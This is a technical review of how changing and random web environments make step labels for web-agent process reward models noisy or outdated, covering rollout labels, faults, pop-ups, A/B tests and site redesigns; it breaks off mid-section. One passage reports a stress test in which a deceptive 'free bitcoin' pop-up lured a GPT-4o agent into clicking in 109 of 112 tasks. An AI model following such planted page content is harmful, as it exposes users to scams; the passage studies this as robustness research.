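# Nondeterministic and changing web environments as a source of noise in the step labels of web and tool-using agents

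## How the steps of a web agent are scored

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a task for a user, typically shopping, booking or document management. The user states the task in ordinary words, for example "order the cheapest 65-watt laptop charger", and the model works through pages until it finishes or gives up. Tool-using agents do similar work through search engines, command lines and APIs. Developers train and test both kinds of agent partly on scores for the individual steps they take. On a live website, such a score can be wrong for a reason that has little to do with the agent. The same click can lead to success in one run and failure in the next because the page, the stock or the network has changed.

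At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be a screenshot, the text of the page, or the browser's internal tree of buttons, links and fields, and responds with one action. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent eleven kinds of action: click, fill in a field, scroll, choose from a menu, open a tab, close a tab, switch tabs, go back, go forward, go to an address, or stop with an answer. A run is the full sequence of observations and actions. In the training system of *OpAgent* (2026), a browser-automation engine opens the starting address and passes the first screen to a model that handles images and text. The run continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit, and scoring begins only after the run ends.

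The simplest method scores a run by how it ended. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that most web-agent benchmarks do this. A model that learns to give such a score is called an outcome reward model. However, a single score for a long run doesn't show which steps were correct. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. In the failed runs on BFCL, a set of function-calling tasks, 64.3% of the steps were correct. In the successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several look-ups, 14.0% of the steps were incorrect. Labeling every step with the result of its run would therefore mislabel many steps.

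A step label is a score or class for one action. A process reward model (PRM) learns from such labels to score each step of a run. Its scores can serve as rewards in training or steer the agent while it works. Dihan and colleagues, for instance, use a PRM to rank candidate actions before the agent executes any of them. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), researchers have mainly applied PRMs to mathematics, code and tables, where there is no environment to interact with, and have recently extended them to agents.

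### Rollout labels and judge labels

Human annotators can write step labels, but they are slow and expensive, so developers look for automatic substitutes.

To make a rollout label for a step in a recorded run, an agent continues several times from the state just after that step to the end of the task. Each continuation is a rollout, and the label depends on how many rollouts succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses eight rollouts per step and tries two rules. The soft label is the share of the eight that reached the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them did and 0 otherwise. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the hard rule for agent tasks such as web shopping, then replaces it with an estimate that needs less computation.

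Eight outcomes are only a sample from an unobserved success probability. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that a PRM which learns to match the observed share exactly may also learn the sampling noise. Rollouts also take a lot of compute. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), a study of agents that repair computer networks, estimates that valuing every action in 30 runs would take 114,520 resumed episodes and about 6,000 GPU-hours.

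To produce a judge label, a language or vision model reads the task, the action and what the agent saw, and gives a verdict without needing a continuation of the run. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) prompts the judge to find the first incorrect step of a run and lists what counts as incorrect: the wrong tool, the wrong parameters, a wrong reply to the user, or a milestone out of order. Dihan and colleagues score something closer to progress. Their model turns the task into a checklist of subgoals, then scores each candidate action against it, with full credit for the probability of a "Yes" on an item and half credit for the probability of "In Progress".

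### Correct, or likely to succeed

A step label can mean either that the step was correct or that success is likely after it. Papers use the term process reward model (PRM) for models that predict either one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes this ambiguity in a footnote and uses the term for correctness. Zhang and colleagues also want to reserve the term for models that check correctness, and they call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. By that usage, a PRM trained on rollout labels is a value model. *SCAN* (2025) adds that the chance of success is specific to the model that completes the rollout, which makes mistakes of its own.

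Results from Zhang and colleagues roughly fit what one would expect if rollout labels measure a solution's prospects better than its soundness. They labelled the same 860,000 mathematical samples once by rollouts and once with a judge, trained a PRM on each set, and tested both on finding the first wrong step in a solution. They used the F1 score, which balances catching errors against leaving correct solutions alone. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored 40.1 and the one trained on judge labels scored 46.5. A third PRM, trained on human labels for only 264,000 samples, scored 56.5. When the same models had to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with scores of 65.9 for rollout labels, 65.3 for judge labels and 64.9 for human labels. These last gaps are tiny, however, and Zhang and colleagues distrust the test because it rewards right answers reached by flawed reasoning.

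*Safety Signals* scored actions in a network repair task by how much each one changed the agent's estimated chance of success. In 85 of 102 states, that chance was already zero before the action, so the score could not penalize an action that made things worse. All 19 actions that a separate symbolic check had marked as clearly harmful scored zero.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's individual steps can be judged correct or incorrect. Xi and colleagues argue that they mostly cannot, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back", and one that must log in before posting a comment has to leave the page it wants and then return. They therefore score a step by the likelihood of success after it and by the change in that likelihood. However, two annotators working independently for Fan and colleagues agreed on 89.1% of steps, which is good evidence that steps can be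 labeled for correctness in tool-using agents. The annotators could consult official solutions and labels from three language models, though, and they needed a neutral class for reasonable steps that achieve little. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches in a reward based on how well an action was executed and what it contributed.

In a random environment, the two meanings differ even for a simple and sensible action. Suppose the agent has to buy the cheapest charger and clicks the cheapest offer. The offer is in stock in half of all runs, but the page does not show whether it is. If it is in stock, the task succeeds with probability 0.9, since the agent may still make a mistake at checkout. If it is not, the task succeeds with probability 0.1, perhaps because the seller restocks in time.

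The click is correct in every run, because a careful person looking at the same page would have made it. But scoring it by what follows gives a high score in one run and a low score in another. In mathematics, a stronger completing model will raise the success rate after a correct step towards 1. A stronger shopping agent may make fewer mistakes at checkout, but it cannot buy a charger that is out of stock.

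Labels of correctness can also depend on the state of the environment. Fan and colleagues give +1 to a step that calls a tool correctly and advances the task, and 0 to a step that runs into an unavoidable outside failure, such as a "not found" error from a valid address. This avoids penalizing the agent for failures it didn't cause, but the same request can get +1 one day and 0 the next.

### The step value

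Call the particular version of pages, data, faults and tool outputs that one run happens to meet its environment draw. The charger example has two draws, in stock and sold out. The step value is the probability that the task succeeds after a given action in a given state, for a given agent, averaged over the draws:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\Pr(\text{success} \mid s, a, e)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $e$ the environment draw. Reinforcement learning has long used $Q$ for this quantity, and Xi and colleagues define it as the expected result of the runs that follow the action; writing $e$ out separately only makes visible what the average runs over. For the click on the cheapest offer,

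$$Q = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

In any single run, the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1, never that value. A developer who counts correctly will therefore measure something near 0.9 if all the rollouts happen while the charger is in stock, and something near 0.1 if they all happen after it has sold out.

The hard rule has a different problem here. If each of eight rollouts gets an independent draw, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^8$, or 255 times in 256. The click then nearly always gets the label 1, the same as an action that never fails.

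### Random environments and hidden state

The standard formal model of a web agent's task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is always in some state, and when the agent takes an action, a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. One observation may not be enough to identify the state, so the agent has to act on its whole history of observations and actions. A reward rule assigns scores based on states and actions.

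*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), classifies environments as deterministic or nondeterministic. In a deterministic environment, an action in a given state always leads to the same next state and reward. In a nondeterministic one, the next state is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same action in the same state can lead to different states and rewards. Li and colleagues also count an environment as nondeterministic, for practical purposes, if its transitions are too hard to model. Their examples include WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, where constant updates and pop-up windows make the next page hard to predict.

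That last extension is looser than the original definition, because something can be hard to predict without being random. A shop's stock count, for example, follows definite rules in the shop's database, so the result of clicking on the cheapest offer is uncertain only to someone who sees the page but not the database. If the state $s$ included the database, the click would have one possible result, and its value would be either 0.9 or 0.1.

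This is partial observability, which is normal on the web: the agent or the judge sees only part of the state that decides the outcome. Dihan and colleagues divide a website's state into a temporary part, such as page elements, scroll position and open tabs, and a persistent part, such as server data and cookies, much of which the agent cannot inspect. Their step scorer can use only the instruction and the history of observations and actions. A label based on that information alone should be 0.5 for the click, since the in-stock page and the sold-out page look the same.

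Restarting from a saved state does not always remove the randomness. *DSLE* (2026), a learning environment built on the video game *Dark Souls*, ran ten trials from the same save file with the same fixed sequence of inputs. The health of the player and of the opponent diverged by step 12, and the fights ended anywhere between step 134 and step 200. Because the inputs were fixed, all the variation came from timing, animation and the opponent's behaviour, which the save file did not control. The test isolates the randomness that comes from the environment, though in a game rather than on a website, and outsiders cannot save and restore the state of an online shop at all.

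### A proof step and a click

A written mathematical proof has none of these difficulties, because its state is the text itself. *From Tokens to States* (2026) formalizes this for language models. The state is the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition only appends that token. Anyone who has the first five lines of a proof can therefore start rollouts from exactly the same state, today or in a year.

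Rollouts from a proof step still differ, but only because the model samples its words at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate this source of variation from variation in the environment. Sampling is often repeatable if one fixes the model, its input text, the decoding settings and the state of the random-number generator. Fixing these does not keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. A web agent's memory only records what the site once displayed, so a developer can restore that text word for word and resume the run after the shop has sold out of chargers.

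Some methods for agents still assume deterministic transitions, an assumption that suits proofs. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the POMDP and then makes this assumption. Xi and colleagues also make it, but their experiments use a simulated shop and two game-like environments, where it may be harmless. It would not be harmless on a live site, because their formula relies on it. They measure the improvement that an action brings as $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $V(s_t)$ is the chance of success just before the agent chooses. They replace $V(s_t)$ with the value of the previous step, $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, since the two are equal when transitions are deterministic and there is no reward before the end.

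Suppose the agent clicks the cheapest offer, an action with a value of 0.5, and lands on a page that shows the charger in stock, so the chance of success is now 0.9. The agent then presses "add to basket", the obvious next action, and the chance stays at 0.9. The substituted formula gives this second action $0.9 - 0.5 = +0.4$, even though it didn't improve the chance of success. If the charger had been sold out, an equally sensible next action would have received $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$.

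## Why the same action gives different results in two runs

In the simplest case, a charger sells out between two runs. Runs can also differ because of the browser, the network, the site's bot defences, the software that picks what each visitor sees, or something an earlier run left behind. These differences last for seconds, hours or perhaps a few weeks, unlike a redesign, which changes a site permanently. Tools that an agent calls without a browser can also return different results for the same call.

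### Slow pages and failed requests

A browser loads a web page in stages, usually the text and layout first, then the images and the scripts that make the buttons work, and those scripts may request more data. An agent that takes its screenshot after a fixed wait can capture the page at any of these stages. If it clicks "add to basket" before the button's script has loaded, the basket stays empty and the run fails at checkout. In another run, on a slightly faster connection, the same click works. A slow load can also hide a mistake, since wrongly clicking "empty basket" has no effect until that button's script has loaded.

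In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) deliberately delayed script files. Agents that controlled the browser through Playwright, a common automation program, did notably worse once the delay passed five seconds. An agent that used Selenium, an older automation program, declined only when the delay passed 30 seconds. These results aren't directly comparable, because the Selenium agent worked on different websites, whose pages load many more scripts. Still, switching automation programs may change the step labels even if the model stays the same.

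Requests can also fail outright. The agent clicks the right link, but the connection times out or the server returns an error code, such as 500 for an internal fault or 429 for too many requests. If the agent gives up instead of reloading the page, as a person would, the correct click becomes the last step of a failed run. Occasionally a failed request hides an agent's mistake. If the agent submits the same order twice and the first request never arrives, the shop receives one order, as intended.

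Kara and colleagues measured how such faults affect agents by placing a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts the traffic, replaces chosen responses with faulty ones and re-encrypts the result, so neither the agent's code nor the website has to change. It simulates a network error by waiting ten seconds and then returning an error page, and a server error by returning code 500. The proxy did not lower the agents' success when it injected no faults.

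The experiment covered three benchmarks, each with its own agent, and the main runs all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. WebArena supplied 660 tasks on self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum, REAL supplied 112 on replicas of well-known sites, including Amazon and Uber, and WebVoyager supplied 643 on 15 live websites. Kara and colleagues also repeated the faulty runs with a short instruction to refresh the page after a transient error. The share of tasks that succeeded was as follows.

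| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with refresh instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with refresh instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Under network errors, the WebArena agent mostly gave up, and its average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The WebVoyager agent is programmed to go to Google when it meets an error, which explains why server errors hurt it so much less than network errors. Kara and colleagues suggest that under a network error the model assumes it can't reach Google either and reports the task as infeasible. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their step counts, which rose from 17.1 to 24.4 per run. The agent seems to have kept trying things that didn't work.

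With the refresh instruction, the WebVoyager agent recovered almost all of the loss from both kinds of fault. (For server errors, the paper's text gives this gain as only 0.25%, but its full results show a rise from 30% to 41%.) On WebArena, the instruction recovered roughly half of the loss. On REAL, it lengthened runs under network errors from 6.3 to 19.0 steps, but the agent solved four tasks instead of five. The experiment introduced all these faults deliberately, so it measures their effect when they occur but not how often they occur on live websites.

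### Pop-ups and bot checks

A pop-up can change the result of a click. For example, a cookie banner may slide over the search button after the agent has chosen where to click, so the click lands on the banner. If the agent doesn't notice, it continues as though it had searched. In a run without the banner, the same click at the same position would have worked.

*RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,513 tasks from the production work of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. Agents check merchants and products on live websites, where they encounter CAPTCHAs, unexpected prompts for cookie consent or a region, slow loading and redirects. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 49.1% of the tasks. When an access restriction, a bot defence or a broken page blocked the intended route, even the strongest models often failed to find another. Chen and colleagues don't count how many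 failures the websites caused, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 50.9% is due to the environment.

A site's bot check may depend partly on how many requests come from the same address and how quickly. A developer who starts eight rollouts at once from one machine to label a step can therefore trigger a block that makes the rollouts fail, and the step then gets a low score because of the developer's traffic.

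The software around the agent can then make it hard to tell why an action failed. Chen and colleagues' system converts both badly formed actions and errors in reading a page into a plain failure signal, to keep the workers that run the browsers from crashing. Someone who sees only that signal can't tell which of the two occurred. The system also ends a run after three failed actions in a row.

Pop-ups can also make a bad habit look harmless, because an agent that accepts every dialog will get good labels in all the runs where the dialog is a cookie notice. Kara and colleagues report that agents typically handle a pop-up with an ordinary close button. They then showed agents a pop-up promising free bitcoin, with a large green button that led to an unrelated site. The GPT-4o agent pressed the button in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks.

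### Pages that depend on the visitor and the moment

Some variation is deliberate. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, point out that search engines shuffle their top results for variety, recommendation systems insert items to learn how people respond, and websites run A/B tests that show different visitors different versions of a page. They also mention personalisation, which adjusts results to a visitor's history. They don't measure any of these sources of variation.

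If the task is to find the cheapest suitable charger, an agent that always clicks the first search result without reading it will succeed when the ranking happens to put that charger on top, even though the action was bad. A careful agent may read the whole first page of results, choose the best charger on it and still fail because the ranking has pushed the cheapest one to page two. In an A/B test, one version of the checkout may let guests pay while the other requires an account, so the click on "checkout" has a different value in each. Sites commonly tie the version to a cookie or an account, so repeated runs from one browser profile may all get the same version, and a developer could easily mistake their matching results for evidence that the site is stable.

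*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of an unannounced interface experiment. It uses ten purpose-built websites with 149 tasks and scores agents by the share of intermediate checkpoints passed. Eight models averaged 54.3% on the normal sites. When some buttons required a double click instead of a single click, the average dropped to 31.3% with a notice on the page and to 26.2% without one. Few real A/B tests would change something so basic, so these figures probably overstate the usual harm.

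Stock and prices change for all shoppers. An agent may correctly choose the cheapest charger and find at checkout that its price has gone up. Another agent may wrongly choose the second-cheapest charger, only for a discount to make it the cheapest before the agent pays. Ding and Wang also describe stale data, where the search page still lists an item that the warehouse no longer has. Chen and colleagues avoided some of this by removing tasks that age quickly, such as flash sales. This is sensible for a benchmark, but an agent trained only on the remaining tasks will miss much of ordinary shopping.

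Session state is what a site stores about a visitor, such as the login, the basket, the chosen country and the filters from the last search. If an earlier run left a charger in the basket and the agent correctly adds one, the order contains two and the run fails. If the agent instead goes straight to checkout, the leftover charger makes the order correct, so the wrong action gets the better label. Starting every run in a fresh browser clears whatever the browser stores, but not a basket that the shop saves with the account.

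Tools can also return different results for the same call. A currency tool returns a different rate in the morning and the afternoon, and a news search returns different articles. Some tools are random by design, such as one that passes the question to another language model. If a task asks for today's exchange rate but the scoring program compares the reply with a rate from last month, an agent that calls the tool correctly is marked as failing, while an agent that recites an old figure from memory may pass.

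### The same fault costs different agents different amounts

Two measurements from 2026 suggest that models newer than GPT-4o handle lost clicks and slow pages better, but still unevenly.

In another of their settings, Bai and colleagues made clicks and text entries fail at random with probability 0.35. The average checkpoint rate of the eight models fell from 54.3% to 46.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 3.3 percentage points, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost ten each. Disruptive pop-ups lowered the average to 43.0%. These drops are much smaller than those on WebArena or REAL, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the models alone. A failed click leaves the page unchanged, whereas an error page replaces it. The agents also had up to 100 steps, compared with 20 to 30 in the proxy experiment, and a checkpoint rate gives partial credit.

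Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, used even newer models, with GPT-5.5 for all agents but one and Claude Opus 4.8 for the other. They injected 42 kinds of disturbance into stored copies of websites and into Android apps, and allowed ten steps per run. Each agent tried each task three times, and a task counted as solved if at least one try succeeded. Timing disturbances, which included incoming phone calls on the Android devices as well as slow web pages, reduced the share of solved tasks most, by 35.3% relative to undisturbed runs. Changes in appearance reduced it by 16.0%.

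Counting a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds understates the drop in single-run success. If an agent's chance of success in a single run falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its chance of at least one success in three independent runs falls only from 0.999 to 0.936. Step labels depend on single runs, where the losses may well be larger than the published ones.

Wu and colleagues tested several web and desktop agents that shared the same GPT-5.5 model but differed in the program around it, which decides what the model sees and how its actions reach the browser. Across all disturbances, OpenManus lost 13.8% of the tasks it had solved, Self-Operating Computer lost 16.6%, and the WebVoyager agent lost 42.9%. The model matters as well. With the same refresh instruction on REAL, Kara and colleagues counted 42 reloads by GPT-OSS under network errors and only 2 by Qwen2.5-VL. Under server errors, the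 counts were 107 and 90.

A rollout label therefore mixes two things: how often faults occur and how well the completing agent recovers from them. If a share $p$ of runs meets a fault, and the agent succeeds with probability $q_0$ without it and $q_1$ with it, the value is

$$Q = (1-p)\,q_0 + p\,q_1.$$

Suppose the WebVoyager agent is at the start of a task, with $q_0 = 0.42$, and a fifth of runs meet a network error. Without the refresh instruction, $q_1$ is 0.02 and the value is 0.34. With it, $q_1$ is 0.41 and the value is about 0.42, assuming that the instruction changes nothing in runs without faults. This one line in the prompt raises the value by about eight points, although the website and the quality of the first step are the same.

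A label of 0.34 is correct for the agent that produced it, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as a measure of the action alone, or to keep using it after the agent has learned to reload.

### Conditions for a deterministic environment

Ding and Wang think that the better remedy is to change the environments. They call an environment deterministic for agents if its responses to any well-formed request meet four conditions:

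- Stability: the same request gives consistent results, within a declared limit on how old the data may be.
- Faithful ranking: results appear in order of relevance to the request, with no shuffling or experimental insertions.
- Verifiability: the agent can check each item, such as a price or a stock count, through an independent channel.
- Bounded latency: the response arrives within a declared time.

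This is looser than the usual definition. A shop could meet all four conditions and still sell its last charger after the agent sees it in stock but before the agent clicks, but the agent would have a reliable way to check the stock just before paying. Ding and Wang accept that shops have reasons to keep varying their pages for people, such as shuffling rankings to give new sellers a chance to be seen. Ding and Wang therefore propose a separate, stable interface for agents.

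Their central argument is a bound on long tasks. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the environment's response to one step is correct when someone checks it against the facts. Correctness differs from repeatability: a shop that shows the same wrong price every time is perfectly repeatable and has $\delta = 0$. For a task of $k$ steps, the bound is

$$P_{\text{success}}(k) \le \delta^k.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, a purchase of six steps succeeds at most 53% of the time, and with $\delta = 0.8$ at most 26%. Ding and Wang's calculation depends on the assumptions that steps fail independently of each other and that the agent never retries.

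Steps on the web probably do not fail independently, because an outage, a block or a test version of a page tends to last for a whole session. Suppose that 90% of sessions work perfectly and 10% fail at every step. Each step then has $\delta = 0.9$, but an eight-step task succeeds 90% of the time, not the 43% that $0.9^8$ gives. Ding and Wang acknowledge in a lemma that when failures cluster, the success rate can be higher than the product of the per-step rates. But they overstate the case when they claim that success still falls exponentially with the number of steps unless some share of sessions is perfect. If the per-step success rate is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across sessions, no session is perfect, yet the chance of completing $k$ steps is $1/(k+1)$. For eight steps, this is one in nine, while the product for the average rate, $0.5^8$, is one in 256.

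Retries matter even more. Ding and Wang give the formula for an agent that may try each step $r$ times:

$$P_{\text{success}}(k) = \big[1-(1-\delta)^r\big]^k.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, eight steps and two tries per step, this comes to $0.99^8$, or 92%. Elsewhere in the same paper, they state that such a task should succeed less than half the time "even with a generous retry budget". Two tries per step is hardly generous, yet by their formula it would keep the success rate above half for tasks of up to 68 steps. They argue that time, cost and rate limits keep the number of retries small, especially when all steps share one budget, which may be true for some deployed agents.

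Retrying can overcome many random failures like those Bai and colleagues introduced. Human testers needed 7.0 steps per task on the normal sites. With a failure probability of 0.35 and no retries, all seven steps would work in about 5% of runs. The testers still completed every task, in 10.3 steps on average, close to the $7.0/0.65 \approx 10.8$ steps expected if they repeated each failed action until it worked. The models kept about 85% of their normal checkpoint rate.

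However, retries only help with temporary faults. Clicking again doesn't help if the charger is out of stock, and repeating "place order" after a timeout may buy two. Assuming no retries does little harm for persistent faults, but these are also the least likely to be independent from step to step. So $\delta^k$ is reasonable only when faults are brief and independent and the agent never retries, which makes it a poor way to estimate how much noise a step label contains.

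*Grounded Scaling* is also a position paper, and both authors work for Alibaba Group, which runs large trading platforms. The paper's thesis is that such commercial platforms, with stable interfaces for agents, are an especially good place to train and run them. Ding and Wang propose a test that could count against their argument. It would corrupt the tool responses in τ-bench, a benchmark with a simulated retail back-end, at five known rates and check whether success falls as $\delta^k$ predicts. They report no results from this test.

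### The agent's own randomness

An agent's results would vary even on a website that never changed, because its language model samples its words. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks. They separated the effects of randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task, and variability in the agent's behaviour, and found that reliability depends on both how the task is specified and how the agent's behaviour varies between runs. For example, if the task is to find "the cheapest charger", the price may or may not include delivery, and an agent can interpret this differently in two runs even if the shop hasn't changed.

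Two experiments can roughly separate the agent's randomness from the environment's. A developer can freeze the site and let the agent sample, so that any spread in results comes from the agent. Or the developer can repeat a fixed list of actions on the live site, as the *DSLE* test did with its fixed game inputs, so that any spread comes from the environment. The second experiment overstates how much the variation would hinder an agent that can adapt, because a fixed list can't respond to a problem by closing a pop-up or reloading a page.

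The two sources of variation, sampling and changes to the site, also affect each other. Even with sampling switched off, an agent can act differently on a live site, because a different page is a different input to the model. Sampling can also change what the agent finds on the site. If the model writes a longer chain of reasoning in one run, the agent reaches the checkout later, perhaps after the last charger has sold.

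Wu and colleagues compared disturbed and undisturbed runs by counting the step insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Even where both runs succeeded, the count averaged 0.81 times the length of the undisturbed run. Some of that difference must come from sampling, because two undisturbed runs of the same agent would also differ.

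## How redesigns and removed content make labels expire

The shop in the charger example will change after a developer has scored the agent's clicks. Drift is lasting change in a website or tool, such as a redesign or removed content, that reloading the page does not undo.

Suppose the developer recorded a click on "add to basket" in March and gave it a high score. By October, the shop may have moved the button and put a link to the reviews at the recorded position. If the shop has deleted the product's page, the recorded address returns a "not found" error. If the page is still there, a newer charger may now be the cheapest, so the old click adds the wrong one. The shop may also have stopped selling chargers, so the task can no longer be completed on the site.

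A developer who replays the recorded clicks will notice a deleted page at once, but a change in which charger is cheapest is harder to notice because the replay still finishes without an error. A label can also expire when the page the agent sees hasn't changed. If the shop starts requiring an account at checkout, the product page looks the same as in March, but the value of "add to basket" is now close to zero for an agent without an account.

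Correctness labels hold up somewhat better over time than rollout labels. They remain true of the stored page and become wrong only when a developer applies them to the current page. A rollout label depends on every page between the click and the end of the task, so one change at checkout can make the labels of all earlier steps out of date.

### More rollouts on the same day

Running more rollouts on the day of labeling does not protect a label against drift. Let $Q_0$ be the step value on that day and $Q_t$ the value at a later date. If the developer runs $n$ independent rollouts on the first day and uses the share of successes, $\hat{Q}$, as the label, its expected squared error at the later date is

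$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q}-Q_t)^2\big] = \frac{Q_0(1-Q_0)}{n} + (Q_0-Q_t)^2.$$

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second term is the drift, and it doesn't contain $n$ at all.

Suppose the value was 0.9 in March and is 0.3 in October, now that some customers must register. The typical error (the square root of the expression above) is 0.61 with eight rollouts from March and 0.60 with 80. The extra rollouts mainly make the old number look more certain than it is. Eight new rollouts in October would give a typical error of 0.16.

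### Scorers that learned the old site

A PRM trained on old pages can also give wrong scores on new ones. Suppose the agent opened the basket before paying in every successful training run, and the shop then adds a "buy now" button that leads straight to payment. The button is a valid and shorter path, but in the PRM's training data, agents skipped the basket only in runs that failed. The PRM may well score the click as an error, and training on that score would teach the agent to avoid the button. A scorer that depends on a checklist written for the old site can make the same mistake.

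The closest measurement concerns recorded actions rather than a trained PRM. It uses Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of 2,350 tasks on real websites, which stores copies of the pages and the actions people took on them. In the usual offline test, an agent sees a stored page and proposes the next action, which counts as wrong if it differs from the recorded one.

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested models on 40 Mind2Web tasks, both offline and on the live websites about a year after the dataset's release. Offline, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, chose the recorded action in 44.3% of steps, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4 and 15.5% for GPT-3.5. On the live sites, the measure was the share of milestones reached, where a milestone is a point that any path to the goal must pass. MindAct came last with 25.5%, compared with 41.1% for GPT-4 and 35.4% for GPT-3.5.

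Pan and colleagues blame both the year of website changes and the offline test, which penalizes valid alternatives. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, and MindAct's training on the same dataset would have helped it offline even if no website had changed. The sample is also small. MindAct completed three whole tasks live, and the other two models completed four each.

### How many tasks expire

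Later papers tend to repeat the finding that 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired in a year. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it from Pan and colleagues, who sampled 780 tasks and found that 96 no longer applied to the live websites.

The 12% figure is probably too low for step labels. Pan and colleagues had already excluded tasks that mention specific dates or times, which expire fastest. They also counted only tasks that had expired completely, although a task can remain possible after the recorded way of doing it stops working. When they monitored the 542 tasks in their final dataset for three months, 3.3% were affected: seven expired, and another eleven were still possible but their recorded path had changed.

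Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks nearly two years after the dataset's release and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated recorded path. Yuan and colleagues cite this as nearly half of the tasks having become outdated, which is slightly too strong, since a task with an outdated path may still be possible. But an outdated path is enough to invalidate step labels, so the 47% is the more useful number here. Pan and colleagues' quarterly rate would give about half that, roughly 24%, if it stayed constant for two years. The random sample presumably included many tasks tied to dates, which may explain much of the difference.

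Xue and colleagues built *Online-Mind2Web* as a replacement, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In November 2025, about seven months after the paper appeared, the maintainers announced that they had updated 36 tasks, or 12%. They gave invalid tasks as only one of the reasons, so fewer than 36 may have expired. Even so, this is a lot for tasks that the researchers had checked by hand that spring, after excluding websites with strong bot protection.

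All these counts are of tasks rather than steps, and they derive from Mind2Web, which covers popular consumer websites. When a task expires, all its step labels become stale, but a changed path may affect only one or two of them. The share of stale step labels in a two-year-old dataset could therefore be well below 47%.

### The same tasks in six designs

On live websites, the design, content and stock change together. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolates the design with six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The first five versions follow web design from its early days to the present, and the sixth is a plain interface. Some old versions have search boxes at the bottom of the page, and one modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks. The human baseline was 97.1%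 on all six versions.

The agents used small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and those that worked from images were the most sensitive to the design. Given screenshots with numbered marks on the clickable elements, Qwen-3 VL 8B solved 2.6% of the tasks in its worst design and 21.4% in its best. Given the page's code, it solved between 20.4% and 27.8%. A rollout label for the first step of a run would therefore average about 0.03 in one design and 0.21 in another, although the goals and content are identical.

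Ishmam and Marino also trained text-based agents on successful runs from some versions and tested them on all six. Qwen-3 4B solved the following shares of tasks.

| Trained on | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 (modern) | Version 6 (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No version | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
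| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised the agent's score by one percentage point on that design and lowered it by nine on the modern one. Ishmam and Marino conclude that the loss often grows with the distance between versions. Qwen-3 4B follows this pattern closely across the first five versions, but Llama-3.1 8B follows it less closely. After training on version 1, Llama solved 18.1% of the tasks on that version, 12.0% on version 3 and 17.8% on version 4.

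Training on five versions worked much better, even on the sixth, which the agent had not seen. Part of this gain may come from the larger number of runs, since five versions supply about five times as many as one. Ishmam and Marino found that, with their training method, success rose roughly in line with the number of runs. A test would need to hold that number fixed to isolate the effect of variety.

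The experiment measured agents' success and did not test any PRM. A PRM that reads the same pages could become tied to one design in the same way, but how much accuracy it would lose is unknown. The agents were also weak, and the success of today's leading models may vary less between designs.

### One control at a time

A complete redesign changes so much that it's hard to tell which change made a step fail. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests smaller changes on six mock Russian websites, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. It has 87 variants of 25 original tasks, each with the same instruction and success conditions as its original. Seventy variants replace a single control, such as a date picker or a guest counter. Twelve only switch to a dark colour theme, and five change three controls on one screen.

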